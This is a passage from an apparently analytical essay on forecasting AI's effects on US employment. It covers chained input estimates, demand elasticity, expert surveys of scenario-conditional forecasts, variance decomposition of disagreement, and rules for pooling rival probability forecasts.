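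A forecaster can also choose the inputs separately for each scenario. Suppose slow progress means 20% exposure, 15% adoption and 20% time saved, which multiply to 0.6% of work hours saved. Fast progress means 40% exposure, 40% adoption and 35% time saved, or 5.6% of hours. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the mean is 3.1%. Averaging each input first and then multiplying gives 2.3%.

### From saved hours to jobs

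Saved hours become lost jobs only if customers don't buy enough extra output to use them. With labour at 53.5% of costs, the elasticity rule multiplies employment by (1 − *x*) × (1 − 0.535*x*)^(−*e*), where *x* is the share of labour saved and *e* is the elasticity. The changes in employment for the low end, centre and high end of the example are as follows.

| Hours saved | No extra sales (*e* = 0) | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 | *e* = 2.5 |
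|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.2% | −0.1% | +0.2% |
| 1.5% | −1.5% | −1.1% | −0.7% | −0.3% | +0.5% |
| 4.6% | −4.6% | −3.4% | −2.2% | −1.0% | +1.5% |

The elasticities are illustrative. The change in employment switches sign at an elasticity of about 1.9, so uncertainty about demand can reverse the result, while uncertainty about the first three inputs only changes its size. The change in employment therefore can't be calculated by adding a fourth lognormal factor, because a lognormal quantity is always positive.

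The table suits a single industry better than the whole economy. Customers who spend less on software when it gets cheaper can spend the savings on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere that the software industry's own elasticity doesn't capture.

### Long chains, missing paths and false precision

When a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of successive stages, each added stage lowers the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named this the multiple-stage fallacy after a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and put his chance at 2%. Six stages at about 52% each give that figure. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* attributes the error to a reluctance to give high probabilities, which is strongest in people who have read about overconfidence. In a passage that the blogger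 jefftk quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Yudkowsky puts another cause first. He argues that each stage's probability must assume the earlier stages have happened, and that people adjust too little when they imagine this.

The objection is serious for job forecasts. Suppose a forecaster splits adoption into five conditions: AI is affordable, legal and reliable, managers approve it, and workers use it. If she gives each one 60%, adoption comes out at 8%, which is lower than any sensible estimate of current use. The remedy is to keep the chain short and to prefer one measured rate covering several steps to a separate guess for each. It also helps to estimate each input on the assumption that the earlier ones turned out high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error. Someone who lists many alternative routes to an event, and gives each a modest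 probability, can make almost anything look likely.

The chain also omits some of AI's effects on jobs. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly criticizes *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* for such omissions, arguing that it claims to cover AI's whole economic impact but leaves out the most important channels. The worked example deserves the same criticism if anyone presents it as a forecast of employment, because it includes no new tasks and no redesign of whole jobs, such as a firm giving AI a series of linked steps and eliminating the position.

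A forecaster can either narrow her claim or add a term for these other paths. Suppose she thinks they could move employment by up to 2 points either way, with 90% confidence, and assumes an elasticity of 1. The added term then accounts for about three-quarters of the total variance, which shows how little the exposure studies can settle on their own. The 2 points are a guess, but stating a guess is more honest than omitting the term, which would assume the effect is zero.

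Ranges can give false precision just as decimals can, because people tend to make them too narrow. If the three input ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time instead of 90%, the 90% range for hours saved widens from 0.5–4.6% to about 0.2–9%. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the errors appear to be very fat-tailed, so huge misses are much more common than a bell curve would imply. The lognormal's tails are probably too thin for the same reason, and the 1.5% is best read as "one or two per cent".

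### Does splitting a question improve forecasts?

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested the idea by having 280 people estimate ten quantities with known answers, either directly or by multiplying estimates of the parts. They measured errors as ratios, so an answer twice or half the true value scored 2.

For numbers in the millions or billions, splitting the problem into parts improved estimates in five of six cases. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents a year were wrong by a typical factor of 93, and split estimates by a factor of 1.9. For small numbers, splitting was worse in three of four cases. Direct estimates of annual immigration from Argentina were wrong by a factor of 4.9, and split estimates by a factor of 47. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting helps when the target is both extreme and uncertain and the parts are easier to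 estimate than the whole. People who split the problem were still overconfident. They expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 9% were.

They also warn that errors in the same direction compound when inputs are multiplied. If two inputs are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of the method, describes multiplication as especially sensitive to correlated errors.

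*Divide and conquer?* (1993) found a less favourable result when people gave whole probability distributions for uncertain quantities. Splitting a quantity into parts improved neither accuracy nor calibration, whether the experimenter or the participant chose the parts. It changed a tendency to guess too low into a tendency to guess too high. The multiple-stage fallacy has the opposite effect, so a forecaster can't assume that a product is always biased downwards.

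The evidence on whether language models forecast better when they break a problem into parts has changed. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) found that splitting the problem gave worse forecasts than a single simple prompt. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better.) The 2026 study used much stronger models. It also treats splitting as a form of extra research effort, so the gain may come from the research. Both studies used questions about whether an event would happen, which are only loosely related to a question about hours of work.

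Splitting this forecast into parts may not make it more accurate by MacGregor and Armstrong's criteria, because a share of work hours is uncertain but not extreme, and the parts are barely easier to judge than the whole. But splitting lets studies of exposure, adoption and time savings all inform the forecast, which a direct guess does not. The forecaster can also make a direct guess and compare the two.

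### Checking the result from the top down

In FRED's series, AI saved 1.4% of work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The worked example's central estimate for 2030 is only 1.5%. It implies a chance of about 70% that AI will save less time in 2030 than it did in 2026, which hardly anyone would believe.

The same survey shows that the wrong input is the adopted share. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of workers used AI in the past week and that it assisted 6.3% of work hours. Without AI, that work would have taken about 8.5 hours for every 100 worked, so AI saved 26% of the time, close to the example's 24%. But those 8.5 hours are about 8.3% of the time all the work would have taken without AI, while the example's exposed and adopted shares multiply to only 6.0%. If 27% of work is exposed, people already use AI for about 31%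 of it, not the example's 22%.

Raising the adoption range to 30–70%, again as an illustration, moves the centre of the forecast to 3.0% and its range to 1.2–7.5%. Exposure then contributes half of the variance and adoption about a fifth. The low end is still below the current figure, which makes sense only if some of the reported savings aren't real or people stop using AI.

Two other estimates are above the new centre but inside the range, so a forecaster should probably raise the centre again. If the savings keep growing by 0.36 to 0.5 points a year (the rate over the past year and the average since late 2024), they will reach 3.6% to 4.2% by mid-2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast from 339 experts that AI will assist 18% of US work hours by 2030, which would save about 6% of hours at today's ratio of saved to assisted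 hours.

Next she should compare the implied change in employment with its usual growth. Only the savings made after mid-2026 matter, because current employment already reflects the earlier ones. If the trend continues, those later savings will be 1.4 to 2.0 points, which at an elasticity of 1 means 0.7% to 0.9% fewer jobs than otherwise. Total employment in the payroll records grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, or 1.6% a year. Four years of AI at this pace would cancel about half a year of ordinary growth, and the number of jobs would still rise.

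US output per hour has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT, and by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity*. The economy has long saved about as much labour each year as the trend in AI savings would add in four years, and employment has still grown. But economy-wide averages don't show which occupations the savings are concentrated in, and the pace could change as AI improves.

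Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the same expert panel's median forecast is for white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030, while some industry leaders expect unemployment of at least 10% to 20%. Saving 10% of all work hours would already exceed the top of the revised range, and it would eliminate 10% of jobs only if customers bought nothing extra. Anyone who expects that much unemployment by 2030 must therefore be assuming much higher inputs or a causal path that the chain leaves out, and can say which.

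## Do experts disagree about AI progress or about its economic effects?

Some industry leaders expect AI to raise unemployment far more than most economists do. The two groups may disagree about how fast AI will improve, or they may expect similar progress but disagree about how it will affect jobs. A forecaster needs to know which, because test results for AI models are evidence about the first question and employment records are evidence about the second.

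Researchers have given opposite answers. Tom Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared published growth forecasts and attributed their differences to different views of AI progress. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed experts and concluded that they disagree mainly about how a given level of AI progress would affect the economy.

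### Three scenarios and the jobs that go with them

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The final sample was 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. They forecast US growth, work and inequality for 2030 and 2050. Each person gave one forecast based on everything they believed, and three more that assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030.

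| Scenario | Research | Software | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Can unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Do the dishes as fast as people | 47.4% |
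| Rapid | AI shortens years of research to months or days | Better than every freelance engineer | Can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%. The scenarios count a capability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, so they already account for cost, one of the steps between a task being exposed to AI and a job being lost. They don't specify adoption, so respondents had to judge it themselves.

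The main measure of work was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The economists' median forecasts were as follows.

| | Outright | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

Labour force participation falls even in the slow-progress scenario, largely because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues therefore measure AI's effect as the gap in participation between the rapid and slow scenarios. In 2050 that gap is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million "lost jobs". "Lost jobs" is a loose label because participation also counts people who are looking for work and can't find it. The slow scenario also includes some AI progress, so the gap leaves out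 any effect of that progress on jobs.

The economists' unemployment forecasts can be used to remove jobseekers from the participation figures. Their median unemployment forecasts for 2030 are 5% with slow AI progress and 6% with rapid progress. Multiplying the participation rate by the share of participants with a job gives an employment rate of 58.4% of adults in the slow scenario and 55.7% in the rapid one. The gap is about 7 million people, a little under 5% of employment. The economists expect a much larger difference in the use of AI, which would assist 8.0% of work hours with slow progress and 24.2% with rapid progress.

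These answers show that economists and industry leaders disagree about more than how fast AI improves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested unemployment of 10% to 20% within five years. Economists who were told to assume AI that beats people at most cognitive and physical work still expected unemployment of 6%.

### Splitting the variance

To measure the sources of disagreement, Karger and colleagues asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of some outcomes, both without assuming a scenario and assuming the rapid one. They fitted a probability curve to each set of three numbers. They had no such ranges for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they merged the two and derived a single non-rapid curve from the other curves. They could do this because a person's overall curve should be a mixture of her rapid and non-rapid curves, weighted by how likely she thinks each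 case is. For about one economist in ten, the participation answers implied a negative variance, which is impossible, and the researchers dropped them.

We can draw a value from all these curves by randomly picking a scenario, then an economist, then a value from her curve for that scenario. Values drawn this way vary for four reasons, whose shares of the variation add up to 100% apart from rounding.

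| Why the values vary | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what happens within a scenario | 78.7% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Economists disagree about what happens within a scenario | 16.1% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario comes true | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario comes true | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
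| Total standard deviation, in percentage points | 1.49 | 3.98 | 6.73 |

Each economist's own uncertainty accounts for most of the variance in the forecasts, 84% for growth in 2030 and 60% for labor force participation in 2050. The rest is disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about the economic effects of a given level of AI.

The 0.3% is so small for a simple reason. The variance that comes from disagreement over scenarios equals

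(gap between the scenarios' average outcomes)² × variance of the economists' probabilities

The published shares imply that expected growth in 2030 is about 1 point higher in the rapid scenario than otherwise, and that the economists' probabilities for that scenario have a standard deviation of about 8 points. An 8-point difference in the probability of rapid progress therefore changes expected growth by only 0.08 points (0.08² / 1.49² = 0.3%). Economists who assume the same scenario typically differ by 0.6 points. For participation in 2050, the difference due to scenario probabilities is 0.3 points, and the typical difference within the same scenario is 4.2 points.

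The method can also attribute more disagreement to AI progress than to its economic effects. Karger and colleagues give an invented example in which one forecaster puts the chance of rapid progress at 40% and another at 10%. Both expect rapid progress to raise growth from about 2% to between 6% and 8%. Disagreement over how likely each scenario is makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within scenarios makes up 3%.

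A simpler comparison supports their result. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-average probability forecast slightly higher growth and slightly lower participation than the rest, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

### The case that the dispute is about AI

Cunningham lists fourteen estimates of AI's effect on growth, published between March 2023 and September 2025, and says "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." The estimates range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to 30% annual growth in Epoch AI's GATE model. A model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh gives 18%. Both models assume that machines will come to do most or all economic tasks within about two decades, while Acemoglu's estimate assumes roughly the AI of 2023.

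AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also starts from the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek, which it traces to three questions. The first is which kinds of work AI can do.

This explains the extremes well, but a published estimate isn't necessarily what its author believes. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years, although his model produces that figure with some reasonable inputs. Much of the gap between 0.07 and 30 therefore comes from different assumptions, and an economist could accept both calculations without contradiction.

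Even without the two models with near-complete automation, the other twelve estimates range from 0.07 to 2.8 points, a factor of 40. Some of this spread comes from mixing total factor productivity with labour productivity, and Europe with the United States. Much of the rest comes from the inputs that separated the four growth estimates discussed earlier, and only some of those inputs depend on how good AI becomes.

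### Does the 0.3% survive scrutiny?

The survey could have counted disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Each scenario bundles research, software, creative work and robots, and respondents had to choose the best overall match. Two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may expect equally good software but very different robots. If their growth forecasts differ for that reason, the decomposition attributes the difference to economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster cognitive progress and slower robotics.

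The merging of the slow and moderate scenarios is a bigger concern, since together they hold 86% of the probability. Economists disagreed widely about the slow scenario, with the middle half giving it between 17% and 60%, and the 0.3% leaves out all of that disagreement. If the probabilities for the slow scenario have a standard deviation of about 30 points, and growth in 2030 is 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, disagreement about AI progress accounts for roughly 1% to 3% of the variance. For participation in 2050, it accounts for roughly 1% to 2%. By this estimate, the published figures are several times too low as measures of disagreement about AI, but the corrected ones are still far below 16.1% and 39.7%.

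The top category, "Rapid," is also open-ended. It covers AI that barely meets the description and AI that goes far beyond it, and people who expect explosive growth usually have the more advanced kind in mind.

The sample matters more. Of 4,866 experts contacted, 147 finished the survey and 121 met the criteria. Only two of the economists came from the pool of Nobel laureates and other prominent names, and only 27 people came from the AI industry. Nearly all the economists thought rapid progress unlikely, so they disagreed little about AI progress. Suppose instead that half of a group put the chance of rapid progress at 10% and the other half at 90%. With the same 1-point gap in growth between scenarios and the same spread within them, disagreement over AI would make up about 5% of the variance. If the group also expected rapid progress to add 5 points to growth instead of 1, that share would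 be about 44%.

Cunningham and Karger et al. can thus both be right about the people they studied. Disagreement about AI progress matters a great deal among people who think that progress would transform the economy, and hardly at all among those who think it would add one percentage point to growth. But whether it would add one point or five is mostly an economic question.

Finally, the survey's interface prominently displayed historical data for each outcome, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to it. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' medians for growth, participation and inequality all have precedents in American history. If the charts pulled the forecasts for different scenarios towards the same historical numbers, the survey understates both the gap between scenarios and the share of variance that comes from AI progress. This is the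 hardest objection to assess, because the published results don't show whether respondents were anchored by the charts or had concluded after careful thought that economies change slowly. In support of the view that economies change slowly, the economists pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and to the time it takes to build power plants and data centres, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

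### Forecasts for occupations and exposure scores

Karger and colleagues also used the survey to test whether economists use exposure scores, at least implicitly, when they forecast jobs. Each respondent saw ten of 43 broad occupation groups, ranked them by expected change in employment from 2025 to 2030, and marked which would grow. The researchers compared the share of economists who expected growth in an occupation with its human-rated beta from the 2023 exposure scores, and found no relationship. They also found no relationship between the scores and the change in that share when the economists assumed rapid progress.

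Economists were most optimistic about employment for personal care workers, other personal service workers, health professionals and the armed forces, and most pessimistic about clerks, machine operators and assemblers. Clerks are highly exposed to language models, but economists also expected employment to fall for assemblers, whose exposure is low. Professionals are often highly exposed, yet economists tended to expect white-collar groups to hold up better than blue-collar ones. The exposure scores cover only language models, while the economists were forecasting how all causes together would affect employment, including robots, trade and an ageing population that needs more care.

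The test is weak, because only about 16 economists judged each occupation and the measure counts how many expected growth, without recording how much they expected. Still, the result agrees with the employment data, where the scores added little to what forecasters already knew about occupations. These economists don't seem to convert exposure directly into job losses.

### What has changed since the survey

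The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues began in June 2025, puts new questions to experts every month for three years. In February 2026 it repeated a shorter version of the survey with 231 experts, including 54 economists. The table compares the economists' medians. (The median probability for the rapid scenario in the original survey was 10%, lower than the 14.0% average.)

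| Economists' median forecast | Original survey | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
| Participation in 2030, outright | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Participation in 2030, rapid progress | 59.3% | 59.7% |
| Participation in 2050, outright | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid progress | 55.0% | 55.0% |

LEAP's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely as the original survey's respondents did, but they did not expect fewer people to work. The two surveys polled different people, so comparing them can't show that anyone changed their mind. The original survey's medians also imply that moving 10 percentage points of probability from the slow to the rapid scenario should lower labor force participation in 2030 by only about 0.2 points, and differences between the samples could easily hide a change that small.

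LEAP's computer scientists, who had no counterpart in the original survey, expected a larger effect. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 with rapid progress was 50%, and a quarter of them expected 30% or less. Murphy and colleagues also found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, a much larger share than in the economists' forecasts of growth. The panel's early questions were mostly about AI's abilities and adoption, so experts seem to disagree more about AI than about GDP, which gives Cunningham some support.

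When surveyed in April and May 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

Karger and colleagues asked which of three scenarios a panel of experts would judge the best match, so their 14.0% for "rapid" is the chance that a panel will pick that scenario, not the chance that AI will do everything on its list. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) criticised a LEAP question that made respondents choose among the same kind of three scenarios. Critics also pointed out that the LEAP question asked which scenario other people would choose, and the Institute revised its report, according to comments on its post *Introducing LEAP*.

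AI already fits parts of different scenarios. In mathematics, it resembles the rapid one. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). In software, AI has probably met the slow description, since the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The moderate description requires AI to complete almost all five-day freelance jobs, which looks further off. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Robots are less advanced. In a proof of concept described in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a humanoid robot packed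 car parts on a production line with 96% success, which is far from being able to help in any home or factory.

A panel would struggle to choose one label for this mixture, and the label would be a poor guide to the effect on jobs. AI that resembles the rapid scenario in mathematics and the slow one in robotics threatens different workers from AI that is moderate in everything. The economists' 14% estimate also predates most of these results, so it isn't current.

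Economists' public statements have changed too. Most economists still see little evidence of disruption but have begun to take the possibility seriously, according to a New York Times report quoted by Wladawsky-Berger. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, called for urgent work to understand AI's effects (Lichtenberg 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*).

Short-term forecasts have changed little. A panel run by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, expected US unemployment to rise from 4.29% in July 2026 to 4.38% in June 2027. The most pessimistic quarter of the panel expected about 4.7%. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November expected growth to continue, and most often put the start of the next recession in 2029 or later. They named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely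 cause of that recession. In that case, people would lose jobs because investors were disappointed in AI, a possibility that no exposure score or capability scenario covers.

### Stating the condition before comparing

Employment forecasts can differ because forecasters assume different AI capabilities, or because they expect different effects from the same capabilities. Two forecasts contradict each other only if they assume the same capabilities. Averaging Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points with Korinek and Suh's 18% would give about 9%, which fits neither paper's assumptions about AI. A forecaster should therefore group estimates by the capabilities they assume, compare them within each group, and separately estimate how likely each group's assumptions are.

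She can then update one part without touching the other. Weighting the economists' participation medians by their own scenario probabilities gives roughly 60.8% in 2030 and 57.6% in 2050. Suppose recent results persuade her that the chances are now 10% for slow progress, 40% for moderate and 50% for rapid. The same medians then give 60.1% and 56.2%. If she also trusts LEAP's computer scientists more than the economists and uses their medians instead, the figure for 2050 falls to 53.4%. (These are approximations, because a weighted average of medians isn't exactly the median of the mixture.)

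In this example, more than tripling the probability of rapid progress lowers her forecast of participation in 2050 by 1.4 percentage points, and changing whose economic judgement she relies on lowers it by another 2.8. Each point is about 2.7 million adults. Stating the condition leaves the disagreement in place but shows her that better evidence on adoption and demand would probably improve her forecast more than better evidence on AI progress, unless she expects rapid progress to change the economy far more than these experts expect.

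The conditions also need to be more precise than "rapid". If software, office work and robots each had a separate condition, with a test that someone could apply in 2030, a forecaster could apply a study of language models only to the condition it concerns.

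## Which rule should combine rival forecasts of the same outcome?

After converting any estimates of other quantities, a forecaster can pool forecasts that predict the same quantity under the same condition, but the result depends on the rule she uses. Suppose three models make the same assumptions about AI and estimate the chance that the US labour force participation rate will be below 60% in 2030. Their estimates are 2%, 10% and 40%. The usual rules give combined estimates from 10% to 17%.

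### Four ways to combine 2%, 10% and 40%

The linear pool is the average of the probabilities, with or without weights. With equal weights it gives 17.3%. The median is the middle forecast, 10%.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three models' odds are 0.020, 0.111 and 0.667. The geometric mean of these odds is the cube root of their product, 0.115, which corresponds to a probability of 10.3%.

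Statisticians call this method logarithmic pooling when there are more than two possible outcomes. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one expert puts the chances of sun, cloud and rain at 60%, 36% and 4%, and another puts them at 75%, 5% and 20%. Taking the geometric mean for each outcome and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives 75%, 15% and 10%. The linear pool gives 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%.

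Averaging quantiles requires each model's whole distribution. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so a model's 10th percentile is the participation rate with 10% of the model's probability below it. The rule averages the models' 10th percentiles and does the same for every other quantile. Suppose each model's distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The three chances then imply curves centred on 62.1%, 61.3% and 60.3%. Averaging their quantiles produces a bell curve centred on 61.2%, also with a standard deviation of 1 point, which gives an 11.6% chance of a rate below 60%.

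The linear pool of the same curves is also centred on 61.2%, but it is wider. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, a tutorial on combining models, gives the formula:

variance of the linear pool = average variance of the models + variance of the models' centres

Here the linear pool's variance is 1 + 0.54, which gives a standard deviation of 1.24 points. The average of quantiles leaves out the 0.54, as if the models differed only by sampling error. The difference grows in the tail, where the chance of a rate below 58% is about 0.4% in the linear pool and 0.07% in the average of quantiles.

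### Rival models or separate evidence?

The right rule depends on why the forecasts differ. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each rule gives exactly the right probability. Averaging is right when the forecasts describe alternative cases, only one of which is real.

Job models are often rivals in this sense. One may assume that firms use AI to eliminate whole positions, and another that customers buy enough extra output to keep everyone employed. If each of the three models has a one-in-three chance of being right, the third model's 40% forecast alone makes the chance that the rate falls below 60% at least 13.3% (40% ÷ 3). The median and the geometric mean of odds are both lower than that, so they are too low.

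The geometric mean of odds is also very sensitive to forecasts near zero. If the first model gave a chance of 0.01% instead of 2%, the geometric mean would fall from 10.3% to 1.9%, while the linear pool would fall only from 17.3% to 16.7%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* counts this sensitivity as an advantage, because an expert who gives an outcome a very low probability may know something the others don't. But a job model may give a very low probability because it leaves out the mechanism that would produce the outcome. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that someone who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and doesn't know which to trust, should average the two and get 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

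Averaging is wrong when the forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose everyone starts from a 10% chance that participation falls below 60%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Two forecasters each find different evidence that multiplies the odds by 6, so each arrives at 40%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 36 and get 4 to 1, or 80%. All four rules give 40%, which would be right only if both forecasters had found the same evidence.

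To correct a pooled probability that is too close to 50%, forecasters often "extremize" it by moving it further away. The usual method multiplies the average logarithm of the odds by a factor above 1. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that when forecasters hold different amounts of information, a small adjustment is more likely to improve the forecast than to worsen it.

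In the example, extremizing moves the forecast the wrong way. A factor of 2 turns 40% into 31%, although the evidence justifies 80%, because the method pushes away from 50% and not from the 10% at which both forecasters started. Tammet and colleagues' formula avoids this by using the starting odds explicitly:

combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ ÷ starting odds

This formula needs an agreed starting probability and evidence that doesn't overlap, and forecasts of AI's effect on jobs have neither. Economists read the same payroll studies and exposure scores, so extremizing would mostly count the same evidence twice. An extremizing factor of 1.5 would lower the three models' 10.3% to 3.7% without any new evidence about the labour market.

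Tammet and colleagues also simulated how much using the wrong rule lowers a forecaster's score. They measured scores in bits, with always answering 50% scoring zero. When one of two reports described the real case, a perfect forecaster scored 0.060 bits per question. Using the geometric mean of odds instead of the average lowered the score by only 0.002 bits, but multiplying the odds lowered it by 0.085, which was worse than always answering 50%. When the two reports rested on independent evidence, multiplying the odds was the right rule, and averaging lowered the score by 0.089 of the available 0.415 bits.

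The loss of 0.002 bits is an average over many simulated questions, and the loss can be much larger when forecasts are far apart. If 17.3% is the right answer for the three models, reporting 10.3% loses 0.033 bits. The choice of rule could also change a decision. If preparing for a fall in participation costs 15% of the damage it would prevent, a government should prepare when the chance of a fall is above 15%, so it would prepare under the linear pool but not under any of the other three rules.

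### Is the linear pool too wide?

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Gneiting and Ranjan had already proved that a linear pool (a weighted average) of calibrated probabilities is not itself calibrated. Their 2011 paper, *Combining Predictive Distributions*, builds on that proof and shows that pooling tends to make the combined forecast more spread out.

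Suppose the change in participation is the sum of two independent effects, one from ageing and one from AI, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. One forecaster knows the effect of ageing exactly and nothing about AI, and the other knows the effect of AI exactly and nothing about ageing. Each correctly reports a standard deviation of 1 point. The error in the centre of their linear pool has a standard deviation of 0.71 points, but the pool itself typically has a standard deviation of 1.22. Averaging their quantiles instead gives a standard deviation of 1.00, which is closer but still too wide.

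The reported variance exceeds the actual variance by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is twice the variance due to the forecasters' disagreement. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves this relationship for a general class of scores, and also proves that averaging the quantiles of calibrated forecasters doesn't produce a calibrated forecast.

These results assume that each forecaster is calibrated, but people are usually overconfident. The linear pool's extra width can then offset their overly narrow ranges, which Gneiting and Ranjan give as one reason it succeeds in practice.

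The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compared the two methods on forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles was more accurate than the linear pool, whether the pool was too wide or too narrow. Wang and colleagues cite a later study in which quantile averaging also did better when the individual forecasts had large biases.

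By contrast, *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examined 49 studies in which experts judged uncertain quantities. The averaged quantiles were the most precise of the combinations it compared, but their precision was often unjustified. In 28 of the 49 studies, a statistical test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the averaged quantiles were accurate.

The linear pool is the safer choice for forecasts of AI's effects in 2030, even if its distribution turns out somewhat too wide. These forecasts are more like the expert studies than like the professional forecasters' predictions of growth a year or so ahead. The professional forecasters have decades of similar outcomes to learn from, while the experts have no past cases of the same kind and may all be wrong in the same direction.

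The median ignores the size of extreme answers, so it protects against typing errors and misread questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median of thirty forecasts generally did better than the mean in forecasting tournaments. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median of experts' probabilities is better calibrated than their average if the experts are independent and calibrated. With only three models, however, the median is just the middle model's forecast, and it would still be 10% if the third model put the chance at 99%.

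### Two ranges for growth in 2030

The choice of rule affects how wide the combined range is for the economists' forecasts of US growth in 2030. The median of their 10th percentiles is 1.0% a year and the median of their 90th percentiles is 4.0%. Karger and colleagues also combined the economists' fitted curves in a linear pool, whose 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.73% and 4.56%, a range 28% wider.

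The pool gives growth above 4.56% a 10% chance. A bell curve fitted to the range of 1.0% to 4.0% gives it about 4%.

Disagreement about the most likely growth rate accounts for only part of the difference. The pool's standard deviation is 1.49 points, while the range from the medians implies 1.17. Removing the roughly 16% of the pool's variance that comes from disagreement would lower its standard deviation only to 1.37. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from economists who gave unusually wide ranges, which widen the pool but hardly affect the median. These economists may simply be cautious, or they may be the ones who took seriously the possibility that AI has no good precedent. A forecaster who reports only the medians assumes they are cautious.

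Karger and colleagues treat the medians as their main results because they regard each economist's percentiles as noisy estimates of the same underlying numbers. They present the pool as showing the full range of expert views, not as the most accurate forecast.

The tails matter even more in the long-run forecasts. For 2050 with rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast of participation is 55%, but their linear pool gives a 14.3% chance that it will be below 45%, a risk relevant to pension and tax planning.

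### Weights from past data

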